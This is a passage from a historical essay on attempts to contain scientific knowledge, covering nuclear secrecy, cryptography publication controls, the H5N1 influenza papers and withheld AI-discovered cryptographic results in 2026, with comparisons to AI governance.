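Soviet physicists had also relied on open publication. Two of them based an important calculation on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain who had questioned whether to publish it. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) proposed military work on atomic energy and pointed to recent research papers, most of them published abroad.

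The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that US journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the letter would probably not have made a difference by itself, because Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. A spy in London had passed on a British report that a bomb was feasible, which reached Moscow in October 1941. Officials did not act on it at first because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942.

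Flerov's inference still matters for anyone planning to withhold research, because specialists abroad can guess why an active field has suddenly stopped publishing. Breit's committee allowed some papers to be published, but too few to hide the drop.

### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

In 1942 the US Army took over American atomic bomb research, which became known as the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists blamed the commander, General Leslie Groves, for compartmentalisation, the rule that each person receives only the information needed for their task. *Classification under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the US rules, traces it instead to the civilian administrators who had run military research since 1940. They wanted to convince officers that academics could keep secrets. Groves then enforced the rule strictly across the project.

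Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalisation had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could produce enough of the light uranium needed for a bomb. British scientists, who had no such barriers, reached that conclusion and told the Americans in 1941. Szilard claimed that without the delay the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He was campaigning against military control at the time, so his estimate deserves caution. But the secretary of the civilian research body also came to think that the body had carried compartmentalisation too far. The Manhattan Project was also slow to use a method of enriching uranium that the Navy had been developing since before 1942. According to Szilard, the project adopted the method only after at least two scientists had broken the rules to pass on information about it.

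The effect of secrecy on safety is less certain. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate that staff at a uranium plant in Tennessee learned of the risk of an accidental chain reaction only because a scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory happened to visit. But according to a later account, the staff already knew of the risk, and measurements eventually showed that their original equipment had been safe.

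Groves had reasons for secrecy besides foreign spies. He said that if he told the leading scientists about the whole project, they would never do their own jobs, because too much of it would interest them. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later described such secrecy as "essential to avoid interference with any such command". It succeeded in this, because very few people in government knew what the project was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The rules kept out Congress and the public more effectively than Soviet intelligence. When Truman took office, Stalin had been running his own project for more than two years, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was sending him information. American physicists outside the project had also worked out roughly what it was doing, as both Urey and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told the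 Senate.

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the government published its own account of the project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report described the general science and the organisation of the work but left out how to design a weapon. Scientists could publicly discuss what was in the report, but this limit did not hold well. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania started from the report and, as Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012) recounts, went beyond it wherever their own knowledge allowed. They had a book ready for publication by early 1946. The report also helped Soviet scientists choose between the possible routes to a bomb.

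### The struggle over civilian control

In October 1945 Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted. It proposed a commission of civilian and military members with power over all atomic energy, and prison terms of up to ten years for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence considered the bill acceptable, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites objected to it. They had tolerated military control of research in wartime and wanted free exchange to resume.

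*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the scientists organised. The wartime project had brought them together in a few large laboratories, so they already had a network. The four main sites agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced another that put civilians in charge. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and because it gave civilians custody of the weapons.

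The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave control of atomic energy to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all fissionable material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs and reactors use, and nearly all the plants that could make it. Even transferring mined uranium ore required a licence. The president also appointed nine civilians to a General Advisory Committee on scientific questions.

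The armed forces had formal input through a Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult it on anything the committee considered to have a military application, including the control of information. If the committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the Secretary of War or of the Navy, either of whom could appeal to the president for a final decision. A military officer ran the commission's weapons division. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, told The Harvard Crimson, in *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, that the revised bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

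Civilian appointments did not settle how much influence the military would have. Hewlett and Duncan record in *Atomic Shield* that Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, complained in 1948 that the commission was reluctant to do anything that might displease conservative members of Congress or the armed forces. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military also obtained custody of nearly every weapon, but it still could not use one without the president's authority, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

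### Secret from creation

McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Witnesses told the Senate that nobody could draw that line reliably. Early in 1946 news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada reached Congress, which settled on a much wider rule. The Act defined "Restricted Data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. *Classification under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that, unlike ordinary classified information, this data is secret without any official's decision. It is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment someone thinks of it until the government releases it.

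Unlike ordinary classification, the rule also covers purely private work. A private physicist could break the law by telling a colleague about a result of their own that falls within the definition. Someone without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and have no right to keep it.

The commission mainly used this power by making requests. In March 1950 it requested cuts to the physicist Hans Bethe's *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, at the commission's request.

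Congress loosened the system in 1954 because it wanted private firms to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Officials could now release information if this carried no "undue risk", a weaker test than before. The new law also allowed American companies to help other countries build reactors, even though Congress had heard in 1946 that reactors bring a country much closer to a bomb. The law relied on safeguards against military use instead of withholding the technology.

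### Dissent behind the wall

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In October all eight members present, including Oppenheimer, the chairman, advised against it. Six thought the United States should never build such a weapon, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to give it up on condition that the Soviet Union did the same. In January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead. The committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, so the public could not weigh the experts' arguments.

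In December 1953 the US government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges cited his past links with Communists and also his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case the following spring. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets, and the board had read government files that the defence could not see. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission then rejected his appeal by four to one. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

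Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb does not alone explain why he lost his clearance. Other members of the committee had given the same advice and kept theirs, while Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers during the war. The commissioners said they based their ruling on his character and associations. But the board's majority had found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, and other advisers could read that finding too. In a secret programme, the officials who receive unwelcome advice also decide who may see the facts needed to give it. An adviser who loses access can still speak in public but has no way to keep up with the evidence.

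### The Progressive and the courts

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a writer with no clearance or access to Restricted Data. The government sued, and in March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish while the case continued. American courts very rarely stop publication in advance, but the judge thought that the harm from wrongly allowing it might be impossible to undo.

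The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing essentially the same information, and the government dropped its case, so no appeal court decided whether the rule of secrecy from creation can constitutionally bind a private person who has never had access to secrets. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, asks whether something Morland could work out had really been a secret, and whether the government gave it away itself by trying to suppress his drawings. When officials sue over an article, readers learn which article to look for and that the government takes its contents seriously.

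### How long the monopoly lasted

US intelligence overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces an official forecast from 1948 that the Soviet Union might conceivably have a bomb by mid-1950 but would most probably have one in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The National Security Archive found that Central Intelligence Agency analysts repeated the 1953 date more than three weeks after the test, and three days before Truman announced it. They had not considered information from the agency's own spies about East German production of a metal used to make uranium. Soviet security was tight, but the analysts had also paid little attention to scientific intelligence.

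The Soviet programme missed its own target of 1947. In 1944 its scientific director, Kurchatov, called the state of the work completely unsatisfactory (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director, Soviet Nuclear Program, to Lavrenti Beria*). Stalin made the programme a national priority only after Hiroshima. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, according to figures Holloway gave the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design that Fuchs had supplied. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built one without the spies, though more slowly.

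Espionage played a smaller part in the Soviet hydrogen bomb than in the atomic bomb. Holloway found no evidence of useful leaks, and the little that Fuchs had passed on was misleading. The Soviet Union nevertheless tested a thermonuclear weapon of a different design in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, and one similar to the American design in November 1955. Even when the design stayed secret, the American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts.

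British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the exchange of nuclear information even with wartime allies. The British government decided the next year to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. The cutoff delayed Britain and added to its expenses, and it led to a third independent weapons programme. The two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958.

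| State | First nuclear test | Years after the first US test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 |
| France | February 1960 | 15 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 |
| India | May 1974 | 29 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 |

Israel is one of the nine nuclear states. It has never acknowledged having weapons, but historians generally date its first ones to about 1967. Test dates can exaggerate how far earlier nuclear states were ahead of later ones. Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998 but could probably have built one by the late 1980s. South Africa made six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

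### Why there are nine and not twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15 to 25 nations had them. At the end of the 1970s, at most seven did, counting Israel. In the decades after the first Soviet bomb, dozens of industrial countries learned the physics but did not build a weapon. This counts against using the Soviet bomb as evidence that control over a technology soon collapses.

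The difficulty of obtaining fissionable material is part of the explanation. Groves told the Senate in 1945 that this had been the hardest task in his project, harder than building the bomb itself. The CERN Courier recounts that scientists at Chicago warned early on that nobody could keep the ideas secret and that many nations would be able to make bombs if they could get the material.

The United States tried to control uranium as well. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the country held 90 per cent of the world's supplies of uranium and thorium. American troops had taken 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviet army was about to take over, and Groves had ordered the bombing of a plant that processed the metal. The shortage alarmed Soviet officials at first, but uranium seemed scarce largely because few people had looked for it. The Soviets found large deposits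 in East Germany in 1946, and prospectors later found more in Central Asia.

Making the materials for a bomb is harder than finding them, but even that barrier has weakened. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp studied the history of gas centrifuge programmes and concluded that many states, including some with modest industries, could build simple centrifuges good enough for a small arsenal without much foreign help. He argued that export controls therefore cannot prevent proliferation, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons. However, Pakistan began with designs taken from a plant in the Netherlands, and Libya bought centrifuge parts and designs but never built a working plant from them. Controls may have mattered most to states like these, which had money and ambition but lacked engineers.

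Their difficulties fit the argument of *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Drawing on interviews with weapons designers and the history of several programmes, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Examples are a machinist's feel for a metal and a designer's judgement about which simplifications are safe. The Soviet and British teams knew a great deal about the American design, yet each took longer than the Americans had. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the skill might fade until a later generation had to reinvent much of it.

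The time the Soviet Union and Britain took to copy the bomb is ambiguous evidence. The Soviet Union had lost some 26 million people and much of its industry in the war, and Britain was short of money. The Soviet timetable also depended on producing plutonium, and a fault shut down the first production reactor for a year. Some of that delay came from inexperience in running reactors, which supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, but it is weak evidence about the difficulty of designing the weapon itself. The Nth Country Experiment, a US test of whether newcomers could design a bomb from public sources, is more direct evidence about design.

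Politics also limited the number of nuclear-armed states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they could obtain civilian nuclear technology, and the existing nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. The United States also guaranteed the protection of many of these states and used its influence to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty had clear failures: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left and built a bomb, and Iraq hid a large programme from inspectors until 1991. No one knows how many members would have built weapons without the treaty, since some had little wish to. But unlike secrecy, a state's lack of desire for a weapon still keeps it from having one after it learns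 how to build it.

### The comparison with AI

Plans for a Manhattan Project for AI borrow from the period when nuclear secrecy was tightest. The difference between a bomb and a model matters most after a theft. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of a bomb, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium, build reactors and train a workforce. A spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can do without much of the tacit skill that went into training it. Building the next model still requires that skill, but skilled engineers are easier to hire from an AI company than from a weapons laboratory.

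Chips are the closest equivalent to fissionable material, and the part of an AI system that outsiders can control most easily. Groves's attempt to corner uranium gave his rival a reason to search for other supplies, and controls on chips could do the same. Unlike plutonium, AI chips have millions of ordinary uses, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips that a given model needs.

Inspectors can check a plant's records by measuring its uranium and plutonium, but no instrument can detect an undeclared copy of an AI model's files. In 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, and within weeks Washington knew that its monopoly was over. A state that trained a powerful model in secret would leave no such trace, so its rivals could misjudge its capabilities for much longer.

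The 1946 law would also be harder to repeat. American nuclear research had developed inside a government project, and Congress had almost no private industry to displace. Frontier AI developed in companies with shareholders and paying customers, and its researchers can post a paper or a program online without an editor's approval. A rule that made AI knowledge secret from creation would need a new statute, would apply to people who had never dealt with the government, and would raise the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open. Defining a narrower category of secret knowledge would be at least as hard as it was for McMahon, because the same methods are used in medicine, commerce and war.

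The history of nuclear oversight is easier to apply to AI. Outside experts who want to challenge the secret threshold in Executive Order 14409 need clearance, as Oppenheimer did. The 1946 Act at least gave civilian advisers a fixed term and sent disputes between civilians and the military to an elected president, though it could not ensure that anyone followed the advisers' recommendations.

The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to copy for AI. A state could accept a power reactor and inspections and forgo the bomb because reactors and weapons are separate things, even though they share materials. The same frontier model can serve both civilian and military uses, so a government that offers another country the civilian benefits may also have to hand over much of the military capability, unless it keeps the weights and sells only supervised access.

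## Cryptography and influenza research: attempts to stop or delay publication

Someone who learns how to break a cipher often needs only a computer to do it, whereas a state that learns how a nuclear bomb works must still obtain uranium or plutonium. Officials who want to contain knowledge about ciphers therefore have little to control except publication. Before the 1970s they rarely needed to control it, because nearly all specialists in cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, worked for governments.

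### The NSA and the first academic cryptographers

*New Directions in Cryptography*, published in November 1976 by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key while others listened. The ciphers of the time worked only if both sides already shared one. Suppose both start from the public numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 17. Bob secretly picks 3, does the same and sends Alice 10. Alice then raises 10 to the power 7, Bob raises 17 to the power 3, and after dividing by 23 both get the same remainder, 14, as their key. An eavesdropper has to work back from 17 or 10 to a secret power. That is easy with 23, but nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer when the number used in place of 23 is hundreds of digits long.

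The next spring Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can quickly find the two primes that were multiplied together to make a very large number.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that published much of the research on cryptography. He warned that printing cryptography papers, or discussing them at conferences with foreigners present, might break the arms-export rules, which treated cryptographic devices and technical data about them as munitions. Meyer wrote as a member of the society and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied having told him to write, and a Senate committee later accepted this. The letter led MIT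 to delay mailing the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it while its lawyers studied the rules. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself, on the advice of a Stanford lawyer, because a tenured professor had less to fear from a prosecution.

In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The rules stayed in force, and researchers did not learn of the advice until a congressional inquiry in 1980.

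The NSA had a firmer legal basis for secrecy orders on patent applications. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received one for a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band radio. Both faced prison if they discussed their inventions. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within about two months. Nicolai also went to the press, but the government didn't lift his order until October. Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic mistake but defended the reasoning behind Nicolai's.

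Inman then tried persuasion. In January 1979 he gave a public speech, which was unusual for an NSA director, and argued that open work on cryptography could show foreign governments how to protect their messages from the NSA or how to read American ones. He wanted restrictions on a small core of such research. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included Hellman and Davida. In 1981 the group rejected compulsory controls and proposed a trial of voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes, but authors could still publish whatever they liked. A committee of five, with a majority chosen from outside the agency, would advise on disputes. Davida dissented because he thought even a voluntary system would discourage research.

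The NSA asked for changes to only a handful of papers. This may mean that reviewers were restrained, or that authors with sensitive results did not take part. The scheme also could not stop a determined outsider from releasing a paper. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to thousands of computers over the internet.

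### Directive 189

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider argument about Soviet access to American science. In August 1982, authors withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego, days before it began, because the Defense Department objected. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was already studying Soviet access, with the help of intelligence briefings. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel reported that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through open research at universities. The panel thought that the United States would stay ahead by working faster, and that secrecy would slow it down.

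The Corson panel accepted limits short of classification for a narrow "gray area" of research that met all four of its conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. The work had to have direct military uses, or civilian uses that depended on production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. Finally, the United States had to be the only source of the knowledge, unless the other countries that had it guarded it just as well. This last condition excludes a great deal of research, since a restriction achieves little if the same result is about to be published in another country.

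President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985, made classification the way to control federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, and said that the results should otherwise remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research meant basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An agency therefore had to decide whether to classify a project, and could not impose vaguer limits afterwards. The directive made an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, so the export rules could still restrict cryptographers.

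Later administrations kept the directive, and it still protects government-funded AI research at universities. But a president can withdraw it without Congress, and it distinguishes fundamental from proprietary research. Much of the most advanced work on AI is now proprietary, so the directive doesn't entitle a company's staff to publish it or outsiders to see it.

### How long the secrets lasted

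The academics of the 1970s had unknowingly repeated secret work at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In January 1970 James Ellis had argued that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a key, though he did not know how to do it in practice. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found a method that was essentially RSA, and two months later Malcolm Williamson found a form of key exchange close to Diffie and Hellman's. GCHQ revealed this in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

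Another secret concerned the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s with the NSA's advice and that the US government adopted for general use. IBM would not explain how it had chosen some of the cipher's internal tables, and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them and uses patterns in the differences between the results to narrow down the key. The technique broke several other ciphers easily, but the standard resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that his team had known the technique since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. The NSA knew it too, and IBM had agreed to stay silent to avoid revealing a method that worked against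 many foreign ciphers.

The last row of the table concerns a hash function, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint. The US government published the function, which the NSA had designed, then announced that it had a flaw and issued a corrected version in 1995 without describing the flaw. Anyone could compare the versions and see that the correction was one small operation, but outsiders took about three years to publish an attack that explained the correction.

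| Secret work | Open rediscovery | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis's idea of public-key encryption, GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Cocks's version of RSA, GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Williamson's key exchange, GCHQ, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis, IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, August 1990 | About 16 years |
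| Flaw in the first Secure Hash Algorithm, NSA, corrected 1995 | Chabaud and Joux, August 1998 | At least 3 years |

The table omits any agency secret that nobody has rediscovered, so the typical lead time may be longer than those listed. But the academic field was tiny in the 1970s, and thousands of people might rediscover a secret that a few dozen could not.

A long lead was not always useful. GCHQ made little use of public-key encryption while it alone had the technique, and the academics' version became the basis of secure commerce on the internet. The NSA's silence about differential cryptanalysis probably protected intelligence sources, but it left a cipher the agency had helped to strengthen under suspicion for two decades.

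Doubts also arose about the elliptic curves that protect much of today's internet traffic. Elliptic-curve cryptography works like Diffie and Hellman's exchange but replaces ordinary numbers with points on a curve, which allows shorter keys. NSA staff generated the "seeds" for the standard American curves in the late 1990s, and later nobody could remember how. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) describes the doubts and how researchers at Anthropic settled them in October 2026, when they found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time of day. Sceptics had some reason for their doubts, because documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a different standard, a random number generator that the US standards institute had approved in 2006.

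### Encryption in the 1990s

By the 1990s anyone with a personal computer could use strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US customs investigated him for exporting munitions without a licence, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The government did not stop the export of printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

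The Clinton administration tried to supply strong encryption that the police could decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher from the NSA. With each call the chip sent a block of data containing an encrypted copy of the call's key. Two government offices each held half of the key needed to decrypt that copy, and would release the halves to investigators with legal authority. To prevent users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip checked a 16-bit checksum in it and would not work if the checksum was wrong.

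Five outside cryptographers examined the Skipjack cipher under security rules and reported in July 1993 that they saw no significant risk of anyone breaking it soon. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the system around the cipher. A 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, protected the block of data meant to let police decrypt a call. Blaze fed random blocks into a prototype card until one passed the check, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, few enough for an ordinary computer. The receiver then accepted the call, but police could not use the false block to decrypt it. Few people bought the Clipper chip, which used Skipjack. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, though not on the complete cipher.

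Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials had told him that he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US constitution. The news outlet SAN credits this ruling with pushing President Clinton to move most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's milder controls in November 1996. Software companies that were losing foreign customers had pressed for the same change. In 1999 an appeal panel held the publishing restrictions unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

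Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules again. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. In 2003, the judge dismissed Bernstein's case after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against him. Bernstein had gained nearly everything he wanted, but the case produced no final judgment that would protect later authors.

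That gap matters for AI because a court could treat model weights differently from code. SAN quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who sees no reason to assume that distributing weights is protected in the same way as publishing research or source code that people can read. Programmers can explain ideas to each other in source code, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights.

The old export limits weakened security even after they ended. To get export approval in the 1990s, American companies had built deliberately weak modes into their products, often with 40-bit keys for encrypting data and 512-bit keys for RSA. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a French student to search in eight days with borrowed computers in 1995. Web servers kept these modes so that old foreign browsers could connect, and many administrators never turned them off. In 2015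 researchers described FREAK, an attack in which someone who controls part of the connection changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the server's weak 512-bit key even though they had not requested one. The attacker could break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing and then read the traffic.

A related attack called Logjam, published two months later, initially affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites. The US government had stopped requiring weak encryption in exported products fifteen years earlier. The people at risk included Americans, whose encryption the rules were never meant to weaken.

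### Two influenza papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

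In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but cannot forbid publication, unanimously recommended that both journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board feared misuse by states, terrorists or careless scientists. Others replied that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that many specialists already had them. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

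The board wanted the government to pass the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need for them, but no system for doing so existed. Officials would have had to decide quickly which foreign laboratories qualified, and could not have prevented those laboratories from passing the details on. In February 2012, 22 experts meeting at the World Health Organization, most of them from public health and influenza research, favoured full publication after a delay.

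At the end of March the board considered revised manuscripts and a classified intelligence briefing, and reversed its advice. It voted 18 to 0 in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected through the air did not die, which eased some of the board's fears. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a leaked letter that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the reversal.

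Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials treated sending his manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules, which exempt basic scientific research. He applied for a licence under protest and received it within days, in late April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the exemption covers a paper like his.

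The board's request delayed Fouchier's paper by about six months. That gave governments and laboratories some time to discuss safety, and influenza researchers agreed to pause the experiments for about a year. But by the time anyone asked for a redaction, the scientists had already done the experiments and told colleagues about them. In 2013 the US health department moved the decision earlier by requiring a special review before it funded similar H5N1 work.

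### The withheld findings of December 2026

In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which is commonly used to protect online banking. Some of the speculation arose from attempts to be discreet. Anthropic had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in a newer kind of encryption, and had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. One of the cryptographers posted a hash of a paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash cannot be reversed to reveal the title, but anyone can use it to check a guess. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that another user had two AI models suggest plausible titles until one matched. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, an organiser of a workshop at MIT also fed the rumours by renaming a session from "Understanding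 the Anthropic results" to "Discussion".

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two new cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattice problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. A large enough quantum computer, if someone builds one, could quickly break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so governments want everyone to move to the new "post-quantum" methods. Anthropic's main algorithm would solve some related lattice problems on a quantum computer in far fewer steps than cryptographers had thought possible, but still far too many to carry out. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, called it "a big theoretical result" that would need many more breakthroughs to become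 a threat.

Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long", since the result had no immediate consequences for security (quoted in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*). Review before publication gave cryptographers time to check the claim and prepare advice, but the silence also left the public unable to tell whether the result was theoretical or meant that a bank's security had been broken.

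Two days later the NSA told operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. A US official said that this was a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published and declined to name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not identify the affected systems or set a timetable for companies, according to The Paypers.

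Neither the agencies nor the companies publicly said who decided to withhold the details. Classification, secrecy orders and the nuclear secrecy rule do not clearly cover a company's own unpatented work on encryption, though an export-control letter could stop the company from sharing it with foreigners. The companies may well have withheld the details voluntarily, as authors could under Inman's scheme, but this time they already had government customers and regulators to consider.

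It is also unclear who knows what the companies found. The government knows at least part of it, and so does Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote on the evening of the NSA's warning. The day before, he had said that companies would have to share such results "very carefully" with critical parties before publication (Nolan 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others issued a joint statement supporting the NSA's guidance. Banks, hospitals and foreign governments use the same encryption, but nobody has published a list of who received a briefing or the rule for choosing them.

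No one has announced an end date either. Prince wrote that "we have time before any potential techniques are released", which suggests he expects a release, but he gave no date. At a White House meeting on 3 December, officials and AI companies repeated that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA, and set deadlines only for other safety measures.

### What independent cryptographers inferred

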